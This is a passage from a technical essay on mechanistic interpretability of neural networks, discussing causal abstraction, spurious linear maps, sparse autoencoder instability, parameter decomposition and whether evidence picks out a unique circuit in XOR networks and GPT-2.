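A simplified case shows how the proof works. Suppose an algorithm has one inner variable, *B*, and we translate a layer of two neurons into two new numbers, *u* and *v*. We choose the translation so that each new number is enough to identify the input. Input 3 might give (3, 3) and input 7 might give (7, 7). We then let *u* stand for *B*. We can always work out *B* from *u*, because we can identify the input from *u*, and the input determines *B*.

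To patch *B* from input 7 into a run on input 3, we replace only *u*, which gives (7, 3). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it translates back into. We check what the algorithm outputs when *B* comes from input 7 and everything else comes from input 3. If it outputs yes, we pick activations that make the rest of the network output yes. We do the same for every other pair. Some activations always remain unused, because there are more real numbers than inputs, so the translation can stay reversible. The full proof repeats this procedure one layer at a time.

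The translation therefore already contains the algorithm's answer to every intervention, and the network only needs some way of producing each answer. Putnam's table did much the same for the rock, but this version is harder to dismiss because the interventions succeed. By this standard, a large network that multiplies correctly and meets the other conditions implements both multiplication programs, so we learn nothing about how it multiplies from the fact that it implements one of them.

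### Trained and untrained networks

A translation might exist without anyone being able to find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore looked for translations with distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and Wu and their colleagues disagreed about. The researcher decides in advance how many of the new coordinates will stand for each variable. For many pairs of inputs, she works out what the algorithm would answer after an intervention and trains the translation to make the patched network give the same answers. The score is the percentage of new interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree.

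They tried three kinds of translation: leaving the neurons as they were, applying linear maps equivalent to rotations, and applying nonlinear maps computed by a second, reversible neural network. For a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects, linear maps worked well in the early layers but much less well in the third. A researcher might have concluded that the network makes the two comparisons early and then discards the results. With nonlinear maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer, so there was no longer any evidence for that conclusion. The most flexible maps scored over 80% even when the network being studied had random weights.

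They found the same in language models from the Pythia family, using sentences such as one in which John gives a book to Mary. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second of the two people introduced. Of the four model sizes they tested, only the two larger ones learned the task, but nonlinear maps achieved a perfect score on untrained models of every size. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, whereas the most flexible map scored close to 100% from the start of training to the end.

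An untrained model has not learned any procedure for choosing between names, so if it can get a perfect score, a perfect score is not evidence that the trained model uses this algorithm. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. However, the scores were low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the sentences used to train the map.

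### Allowing only linear maps

An obvious response is to allow only linear translations, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones. This blocks the proof, which relies on sending (7, 3) anywhere regardless of where other pairs go. A linear map can't do that, because its values at a few points determine its values everywhere. The restriction also excludes the translation of *M*\*, where *B*₂ has to be 1 when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are both 0 or both 1, and 0 when they differ. No weighted sum of the two has this pattern, even with a constant added.

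There is also a reason to think that linear maps fit how networks work. A neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can use a variable directly if the previous layer encodes it linearly. If the encoding is more complicated, later neurons have to decode it first. The results for the largest Pythia model also support this view, because the linear maps' scores rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did, instead of being high from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but they cannot give a formal reason why it should. However, the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

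The main objection to allowing only linear maps is that some networks encode information nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that other researchers trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. The activations were a sum of vectors, one for each symbol in the sequence. A vector's direction encoded which symbol it was, and its order of magnitude encoded the symbol's position. If a symbol occurred twice, both of its vectors lay along the same line, so no linear map could separate them. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no one who had found a nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model. But if such a variable exists, a researcher who allows only linear maps will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't implement an algorithm that it uses.

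Restricting researchers to linear maps amounts to a hypothesis that networks store information linearly. This is better than a convention because experiments can provide evidence against it. But researchers can't test the hypothesis just by searching with linear maps, since that search already assumes it.

### When gender seems to control the verb

A more recent result shows that linear maps can also find algorithms that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with an absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent English model follows this rule. But a model may well encode the subject's gender, which it needs to choose pronouns, and may have another direction in activation space that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.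 A linear map can combine the gender encoding with that direction.

A toy case with two numbers makes the trick easier to see. Let *g* be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. Let *n* control the verb, which is singular if *n* is negative and plural if it is positive. All the subjects are singular, so *n* is always −1, and *g* has no effect on the verb. Now translate these numbers into

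*u* = *g*

*v* = *n* − *g*

For "the man", *u* is −1 and *v* is 0. For "the woman", *u* is 1. If we patch this *u* into the run on "the man" and leave *v* at 0, we get *g* = 1 and *n* = *v* + *g* = 1, so the verb becomes plural. Gender appears to control the verb only because of how we defined *v*.

A pure rotation is less effective here. If we patch along the line halfway between the two axes, *n* rises only from −1 to 0, which is not enough to make the verb plural. The map above worked because it also skews the space. Sutter and colleagues prove that some linear map will create a false connection of this kind whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter assumptions.

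They then searched for such connections in real models. The search could rotate the activation space and then apply any reversible linear map to just two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they found a variable through which the subject's gender strongly affected whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb. Rotations alone had a less consistent effect.

This example would mislead nobody, but their other example is a plausible hypothesis about how a model adds. To compute 27 + 64, people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for carrying, then patching in its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find such a variable using rotations. Sutter and colleagues found one that had the predicted effect by using the slightly more flexible maps.

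Further tests suggested that the model wasn't using the carry signal. When they ablated the two coordinates that the map had found, accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and about the same after ablating two random coordinates. They also moved the activations within these two coordinates. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but moving along it did not change the answer. Moving at right angles to it raised or lowered the answer by 10. When they repeated this for grammatical number, which the model does use to choose verbs, the same direction both separated the sentences by number and changed the verb. The search could also link the carry signal to changes in the answer by amounts other than 10, which make no sense as carrying.

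The ablation result is strong evidence but not conclusive, because other components may have compensated. The model might also encode a genuine carry variable nonlinearly, as Sutter and colleagues note. They do not fully define what makes two directions unrelated in a model's computation. One sign they suggest is that the two concepts are unrelated in the training data. That works for gender and verb number because we already know English grammar. For an unfamiliar task, a researcher may not know which concepts ought to be related, and she will have to rely on experiments like the ablation.

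Tighter limits on linear maps may help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, allows for more than one alignment between two causal models and defines a representation using linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. Such a limit would exclude the skewed map in the toy case, which lengthens some vectors. It would still permit every rotation, so it would not remove the problem entirely.

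### Asking what the states represent

We could require the states in question to represent what they stand for in the algorithm, instead of restricting the mathematics. On this view, *M*\* doesn't implement the algorithm because nothing in it represents whether the faces match.

Geiger and colleagues doubt that this gives an independent test. They think an internal state gets its content largely from its causal role, which the algorithm describes, so if loose translations allow too many algorithms, they will also allow too many representations. They also argue that *M*\* meets Harding's conditions of information, use and possible error. No set of activations in *M*\* stands for *B*₁, so they identify the representation with the operations that set *B*₁ to one value or the other. On an input where the shapes match, the operation that sets *B*₁ to 1 leaves the answer unchanged, and in that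 sense the circuit already represents the shapes as matching.

This seems to count too much as use. *D*₁ carries the information that the shapes match, but *C* never receives anything from *D*₁. The operation that sets *B*₁ affects the answer only because it installs a new mechanism for *D*₂. If "use" means that the system relies on the information when nobody is intervening, *M*\* fails the condition, and so does the link between gender and verbs.

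A stricter notion of use would still allow the translation from the proof. Each new coordinate in that translation identifies the entire input, so it carries information about the faces along with everything else, and the network certainly uses some of that information. To reject the translation, we would have to explain what makes a state carry information about the faces *in particular*. An account based on the state's history, such as what it was trained to respond to, might explain this, but it would need evidence that we cannot get by intervening on the finished network.

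### Accepting the levers

Another response is to welcome the theorem. Geiger and colleagues suggest treating the proof as a method for controlling a network through concepts that people understand. If a researcher wants the network to behave as if the two shapes matched, she can use the translation to find which activations to write in. She can change one variable without disturbing the rest, and the interventions reliably have the predicted effects. On Woodward's view, this sort of control is what makes a causal explanation good. Geiger and colleagues are therefore inclined to say that causal abstraction is sufficient as well as necessary for implementation, at least if we want to explain only a single, precisely defined behaviour.

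They are right that such a translation gives real control over the network. If someone finds one that makes the network answer yes whenever the algorithm would, she can use it to make the network answer yes. But she could get the same control by running the algorithm on her own computer and overwriting the network's output with the result. That would teach her nothing about the network, because the algorithm would be computing the answer. The translation in the proof is not much different, since someone has to consult the algorithm to decide where each new combination of values should go.

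This objection applies to a real case, the untrained Pythia models. The levers worked perfectly in these models, which could not do the task, so they cannot explain success in the models that could. The levers may also be hard to find. In the experiments with pairs of objects, one algorithm began by copying the first object. Agreement with it stayed at about 50% even with nonlinear maps, apparently because the maps were not flexible enough. Geiger and colleagues accept that if the required interventions are too complicated for anyone to carry out, we may hesitate to call the result a good explanation. They also think that how a network implements an algorithm matters for predicting what it will do with new kinds of input.

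### Counting the cost of the map

If a complicated translation can do the algorithm's work, a researcher has to take its complexity into account. The same issue arose with probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn to solve a task by itself, and its accuracy is then weak evidence about the network. Researchers trained probes on arbitrary labels to see how much the probes could memorise, plotted accuracy against complexity, and measured the length of a description of the probe and its errors. Measuring description length is close to Dennett's test for real patterns. A translation that has to list an answer for every combination of inputs is no shorter than a direct list of the network's behaviour.

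None of these methods became standard, and researchers still have no agreed way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy is worth. But a researcher can compare her result with others that used equally flexible maps without settling that question. She can repeat her search on an untrained copy of the network and look for an algorithm that the trained network surely doesn't use, such as the one that picks verbs by gender. If an equally flexible search finds that algorithm too, finding a variable for carrying is weak evidence that the model carries.

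## Whether a network has natural parts

To say that a component controls an answer, a researcher must first decide what counts as a component. The 18 "Lion King" neurons, the head that recovers "drawer" and the direction that Anthropic subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations are three different kinds of part. If the network determines which kind is right, researchers who use the others are describing it badly. Otherwise, a causal claim about a component depends on which kind of part the analyst chose before running any experiment.

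### Total cholesterol and a scarlet chip

Philosophers call this the problem of variable choice, and Woodward wrote a paper about it in 2016. A standard example is cholesterol, which the blood carries in two main forms, LDL and HDL. Suppose that LDL harms the heart and HDL protects it to the same degree, so that

risk = *L* − *H*

A doctor might ask whether total cholesterol, *T* = *L* + *H*, raises the risk. If she describes the blood by *T* and *H*, the risk is *T* − 2*H*, so raising *T* with *H* fixed raises it. If she describes the blood by *T* and *L*, the risk is 2*L* − *T*, so raising *T* with *L* fixed lowers it. As in the small network whose output was *a*₁ + *a*₂, the answer depends on what stays fixed, but here the effect reverses instead of disappearing.

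Woodward suggested several criteria for a good variable, including that we can set it independently of the others and that setting it has a definite effect. Total cholesterol does badly on the second because the effect of raising it depends on which form of cholesterol increases. These criteria rule out fewer variables in a network, where almost any reversible mixture of two activations gives two new quantities that a researcher can set independently.

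Laura Franklin-Hall argued in the same year that interventionists such as Woodward don't effectively restrict the choice of variables, so their theory can't explain why some explanations are better than others. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red, and someone shows it a scarlet chip. "Because the chip was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. But if the only alternative considered is cyan, the pigeon pecks exactly when the chip is scarlet, and the two explanations do equally well. An interpreter could make the same mistake by calling a direction "Scar" when it stands for villains in general, if she never tests another villain.

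### Neurons, heads and directions

Neurons are better candidates for natural parts than arbitrary mixtures of activations are, because an MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The residual stream, the running list of numbers passed between layers, has no comparable step, so its individual entries are weaker candidates.

But a function may be spread across many neurons, each of which may also help compute other functions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, one for each input. The functions shared neurons, so individual neurons did not match individual functions.

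Attention heads can share work too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports a mechanism in one attention layer of a small language model that makes most of the layer's six heads attend to earlier punctuation, at different distances in different heads. The head that recovers "drawer" might similarly belong to a part that spans several heads.

Directions in activation space can span several neurons, which makes them more flexible than individual neurons. But there are infinitely many directions, so a researcher who uses them needs a rule for choosing among them.

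### How a sparse autoencoder chooses

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from examples. It takes a list of activations *x* from one place in the network and converts it into a longer list *f*, whose entries are called latents. It then tries to rebuild the original list from them:

*f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d*f* + *b*_d

The function σ sets most latents to zero. Each column of *W*_d is the direction that one latent contributes when it is active, and researchers usually name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

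‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*)

where the first term measures the error in rebuilding *x*, and *S* penalises the use of many latents at once.

The analyst picks the layer, the training text, the number of latents (the dictionary size) and λ, which sets how much error she will accept in return for fewer active latents. She also picks the form of σ. In the "TopK" version, for example, σ keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

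The sparsity penalty can lead an autoencoder to learn the wrong parts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. An autoencoder with six latents can use one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. With nine latents, it can use one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The penalty is lower with nine latents, even though the network doesn't represent blue squares as a unit.

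Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger autoencoders approach a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. To test for completeness, they added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it supplied information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated information already there.

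Latents tended to improve the reconstruction when their cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 fell below that threshold when compared with the smallest dictionary. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure".

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents were indivisible by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy and Germany, among others. A language model given only the descriptions of these component latents picked the right original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

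These results are strong evidence that researchers need more than a bigger dictionary. They are weaker evidence that networks have no natural parts, which Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain about. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. Also, a direction can equal a sum of others even if the network doesn't build it from them. For example, Braun and colleagues suggest that "Einstein" points partly in a physics direction because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to both.

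### Changing only the seed

An analyst at least knows she has chosen a dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's initial weights. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order.

Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them one-to-one across the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in each one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3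 8B with different seeds shared only 30% of their latents.

Some latents that appeared under just one seed were easy to interpret, so a researcher who trained a single autoencoder could find a convincing feature that a second run would miss. Disagreement between seeds grew with dictionary size, shrank with longer training, and was greater for TopK autoencoders than for an older type. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust to a change of seed, but Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies of this kind used smaller dictionaries and the older type.

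Counting latents also gives rare, unimportant ones the same weight as common, important ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independent run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial properties of the text.

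Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in an artificial model whose true features were known, autoencoders could find the right subspace on every run but represent it with different directions. If this also happens in language models, as they conclude, the network determines the subspace, but the directions within it depend on the autoencoder's random seed. An attribution to the whole subspace would then hold across seeds, but an attribution to one unstable latent would not.

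### The same features in other networks

A realist can also look for features that recur in separately trained networks, since the accidents of one training run would not explain the recurrence. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues reported that several image models with different designs had neurons that detect curves. The evidence from neurons in language models is weaker. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently fired on the same inputs. The models might still share features that are represented by combinations of neurons.

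Analyses can agree just because they share a method. Researchers had apparently succeeded in matching features between autoencoders on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all of these autoencoders had started from the same random seed, and they think the positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

If a feature really recurs across networks, that is good evidence that it is not an artefact of the analyst's settings. But networks trained on similar text will learn similar regularities, so a recurring feature may reflect the text more than how each network divides its work. We also can't *define* a feature as something that large networks reliably dedicate a neuron to. Braun and colleagues object that this definition is somewhat circular, because it defines objects in one network by objects in others.

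### Splitting the weights

Braun and colleagues have a more ambitious answer for the realist. Activations are the results of a network's mechanisms, so they look for the mechanisms themselves in the weights. They write the complete list of weights θ as a sum of components,

θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ

and train the components to meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. They measure simplicity by rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that a component reads from or writes to. Together, the conditions are meant to give the shortest description of the mechanisms the network uses on each input.

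If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, for example, a researcher should be able to delete it without changing the network's output on inputs where that fact is irrelevant. Requiring the components to add up to the original weights should also discourage needless splitting. An autoencoder can replace one broad latent with ten narrow ones, but any extra components must still add up to the same weights.

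In the network with 50 neurons, the method found a component for each of the 100 functions. This is encouraging, although such methods needed extensive tuning to work on toy networks. A test on another toy network is less informative. Braun and colleagues treated certain pieces of its weights as the true mechanisms because they were faithful, minimal and simple, which are the properties the method is designed to find. Recovering those pieces shows that the method can find components with these properties, but not that these are the right properties to use.

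*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation the method needs and made it less sensitive to its settings. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a later version to a language model with 67 million parameters, dividing its weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces. About 10,000 of these were ever used, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. The method requires the output to stay roughly the same when any combination of the pieces it marks as unimportant is removed, and it searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

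They then varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number. The number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. With methods that decompose activations, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size.

This is good evidence that the analyst's choice of size need not determine how many parts she finds. But the parts could differ between runs even if their number stays constant, so a researcher would have to match them across runs, as Paulo and Belrose did for latents. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, do report reproducible circuits from a variant that uses less compute. This variant finds parts only for the inputs that a researcher selects, and puts everything else into one catch-all component.

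The account of the 67-million-parameter model is also incomplete. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. Longer searches for damaging combinations found some that made its output very different from the original's, although Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a correct decomposition must survive every such search.

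### What counts as short

Several patterns in the same data can pass Dennett's test, but parameter decomposition looks for the shortest description, and someone has to decide how to measure length.

Suppose a network has two mechanisms, A and B, each of rank one. Some inputs need both and the rest need only one. For every input, we add up the ranks of the components in use and charge a fixed fee per component. We can either list A and B separately or merge them into one component of rank two, which is then in use on every input. Here are the total costs for 100 inputs:

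| Inputs that need both | Fee per component | Cost as two components | Cost as one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 280 | 300 |
| 60 | 1 | 320 | 300 |
| 40 | 3 | 560 | 500 |

The network has two parts in the first row and one part in the others, although its weights are the same throughout. Only the inputs differ between the first and second rows. A realist can reply that the text the network was trained on is the natural choice of inputs, because it shaped the mechanisms. The choice of fee is harder to defend, because the training doesn't determine what it should be.

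One could try to set the penalty by measuring everything in bits. This requires choosing a code, but by the invariance theorem, the lengths of an object's shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. The choice of language therefore has little effect on the length for a large enough object. It may still affect how a network is divided into parts, because two descriptions of nearly equal length can divide the same network differently.

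Existing methods are further from this ideal. The 2026 version minimises a sum of five terms whose weights the researchers choose. Braun and colleagues also concede that their measure of rank can make a computation look more complicated if the network spreads it over several layers.

Rank can even fail to distinguish mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss an artificial network with 64 circuits in eight groups, where the circuits in each group add up to a single piece of rank one. Their main penalty, on the number of pieces in use, does not favor 64 parts over eight. To encourage finer divisions, they added a penalty on pieces used too often, though they say they are not confident that it is the best choice. They know that 64 is the right answer here because someone designed the network that way. No one has such an answer for a trained language model, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge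 that it is a philosophical question whether such networks have "ground truth" mechanisms at all.

A criterion that involves choices can still find real parts if the same parts appear under every reasonable choice. If only five of the 100 inputs needed both A and B, listing A and B separately would give a shorter description for any penalty below 19. If 60 inputs needed both, it would do so only for penalties below about 0.67. So a network may have natural parts where its mechanisms rarely work together, and no natural division where they usually do. Researchers can test for this by varying the seed, the data and the penalties, and checking which parts remain.

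## Whether the evidence picks out one circuit

Two researchers could agree that neurons are the right parts, study the same behaviour with the same interventions, and still propose different circuits that both pass every test. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability, asking whether the field's standards allow only one explanation of a given behaviour. Researchers seem to assume they do when they write about "the" circuit for a task.

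### Every circuit in a tiny network

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a language model, so Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search more or less completely. Their main example computes XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, one output neuron and 18 connections.

Some researchers find a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. Méloux and colleagues followed this approach. For each part of the network that linked the inputs to the output, they deleted everything else and checked whether that part still computed XOR. Eighty-five of these parts did so perfectly.

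They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron. A neuron's activation can take many values but a gate's output is only 0 or 1, so they had to draw a boundary between low and high activations. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are, it computes OR with a boundary at 0.3 and AND with a boundary at 0.7. An interpretation counted as valid if the gates were consistent, meaning that each neuron's label followed from the labels of the neurons feeding it. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

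Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried this with two formulas for XOR, assigning each formula's inner steps to different groups of neurons in turn. They tested each assignment by activation patching. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 ways to copy a step's value from a run on one input into a run on the same or another input. An assignment was perfect if the network and the formula gave the same answer all 16 times for every step. After the researchers dropped any assignment that a broader one already covered, 159 perfect assignments remained, including some for each formula.

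They call two explanations incompatible if both are meant to explain the same behaviour and simplify the network by the same strategy, but describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. A description of an animal's cells is compatible with a description of its organs, because the two simplify the animal differently. Most of the explanations of the XOR network are incompatible with each other.

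### Differences that don't matter much

The counts overstate how many different explanations of the network fit the evidence. Méloux and colleagues did not require a circuit to be as small as possible, so a circuit that works and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two.

Some of the rival algorithms are also the same algorithm described differently. In a second XOR network, which Méloux and colleagues describe in more detail, four formulas had perfect assignments. One was "A or B, and not both", and another was "not (both or neither)". These are the same calculation with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped in the inner neurons, and they can use the same neurons. The other two formulas differ from each other in the same way, and both add a redundant check that at least one input is 1.

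Other rival interpretations differ only in cases that no input produces. One circuit in this network had 24 interpretations. Two of them agree on every neuron's label for every input, but in one the output neuron computes "not P" and in the other it computes "Q and not P", where P and Q are the two neurons feeding it. These gates differ only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens on any input. An experimenter could produce this case by patching, and the network's output would then favour one of the two interpretations.

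The neuron that can be read as either AND or OR is a different case, because both readings are correct. Its activation is 0.1 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when one is, and 0.9 when both are, so it computes OR if the threshold is 0.3 and AND if the threshold is 0.7. The readings seem to conflict because a gate has only two outputs and the neuron has three levels. It is better described as adding its inputs. An experimenter can still ask whether later neurons respond to the step from 0.1 to 0.5, the step from 0.5 to 0.9, or both.

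Even after these corrections, more than one explanation remains. In the second network, either of two neurons could be the one that computes "A or B". So the standards that Méloux and colleagues tested do not guarantee a unique explanation, although 45,500 is a poor measure of how far they fall short.

### Bigger networks and more tasks

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped any circuit that included more than about 70% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment.

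Giving a network more tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute up to six gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. They had expected a fall, reasoning that a network with several tasks has to use its neurons more efficiently.

A language model is far larger than these networks and performs far more tasks, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger, somewhat more realistic network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. But those layers were only three neurons wide and the network had a single task, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

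### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 directly. They mostly used the task with names, in which the model should say that John gave the book to Mary. GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections between its components on their way of counting, which is too many to try every subset. Instead, they gave every connection an adjustable switch and trained the switches to minimise

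error on the task + λ₁ × size + λ₂ × incompleteness + λ₃ × overlap

where the λs set the weight of each penalty. A circuit is complete if the rest of the network fails at the task without it. The overlap term penalises connections that an earlier search has already used, so each new search has to look elsewhere. Everything outside the circuit is set to zero.

Two of the circuits Chen and colleagues found had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both ranked the right name higher on every test prompt. The circuits shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, though two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

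Neither circuit makes up for the loss of the other. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance level, even though nearly all of the second circuit was still there. Removing the second circuit had the same effect. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both, or the rest of the network interferes when one circuit is missing. The search also made this result more likely, because it gave higher scores to circuits whose removal ruins performance.

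Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are all active while the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that each circuit can do the task when it is isolated. A search over 32,500 switches might assemble a working circuit out of parts that do something else in the intact model. Running the same search on an untrained copy of GPT-2 could test this. A similar check discredited the flexible translations that Sutter and colleagues studied, which worked even on untrained models.

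### A circuit with three connections

Chen and colleagues repeated the search until they had 20 circuits, averaging about 930 connections and almost perfect accuracy. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20, but those 11 by themselves gave the right answer more than 90% of the time. If the searches had picked connections at random, practically none would be expected to appear in all 20. The shared connections therefore seem to be evidence that the task has a privileged mechanism. Chen and colleagues conclude that it has none, because the shared set is small and shrinks as more circuits are added.

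Within these 11, Chen and colleagues found three that together were right 86.7% of the time. They form a single path from the input through the first MLP layer to one attention head in the eleventh layer, and then to the output. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Guessing would give 50%, so the damaged model usually ranked the wrong name above the right one.

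A circuit can be sufficient in isolation without showing how the whole model works, and this path is probably an example. Wang and colleagues found that this head normally lowers the score of whichever name it attends to. In the isolated path, the head receives no input that could direct its attention to particular words, so it presumably attends to every word equally and lowers a name's score once for each mention. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" gets the higher score. If that is right, the three connections solve the task by penalising repetition, whereas the intact model also has heads that find the right name and copy it.

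Chen and colleagues also argue that even the three-connection core is unnecessary. When they prohibited all three connections, their search found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. But after they split the prompts by whether the right answer was the first or the second name mentioned, it found good circuits for each half without the core. Splitting the prompts weakens this evidence because it makes the task easier. If the answer is always the first name, a circuit can produce that name without detecting which name was repeated.

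### How much the circuit has to reproduce

The number of rival circuits depends on what a circuit is required to do. Chen and colleagues showed this with Edge Pruning, another method that trains switches. They compared runs where the circuit only had to prefer the right name with runs where it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token.

| What the circuit had to match | Average connections | Connections common to all runs |
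|---|---|---|
| The right name | 320 | 35 |
| All next-token probabilities | 499 | 226 |

With the stricter requirement, nearly half of a typical circuit appeared in every run. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra agreement comes from connections that preserve the model's output in general and have little to do with names. That may be partly true, but a stricter requirement also excludes many circuits that reach the right name in some way the model doesn't. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations for networks that had more gates to compute.

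The result also depends on the values that replace removed connections. An older method called ACDC removes connections one at a time, and Chen and colleagues varied the order in which it considered attention heads. When ACDC used replacement values from another prompt, 29% of the connections selected in at least one run were selected in every run. When it used zeros, only 4% were.

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If each connection adds a small amount to the model's preference for the right name, different sets of connections can add up to nearly the same total. Small differences in the total won't change the answer if the model prefers that name by a wide margin. Suppose, for example, that ten components each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the model gives that answer whenever the total is at least 4. Any four of the ten are enough,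 so there are 210 smallest sufficient circuits, and many pairs share no components. Their proof assumes that contributions add, and it leaves out some of the network's operations.

The accurate description is that ten components contribute equally and any four suffice. A researcher would be wrong to report one of these four-component circuits as *the* mechanism, or to conclude that the mechanism is whatever she says it is. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation must account for every component or give causal grounds for leaving it out, a standard that would lead her to the accurate description.

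### Groups that change an answer

In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, each circuit is enough to produce the right answer. Goodfire's Lion King demonstration instead concerned neurons whose removal changes an answer, and there can be many such groups of neurons for other reasons.

Yavuz tested this on three small models, using two-step questions like the one whose answer is "Scar". For each model and question, he chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the question's first step, which in the example has the answer "Simba". He then did the same for every subset of the 12, or 4,096 subsets per question. A subset "flips" the answer if overwriting it makes the model rank the intermediate answer above the final one. The full group flipped most answers, and random groups of 12 flipped none.

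| Model | Answers the full group flipped | Of these, answers that two disjoint subsets could each flip |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

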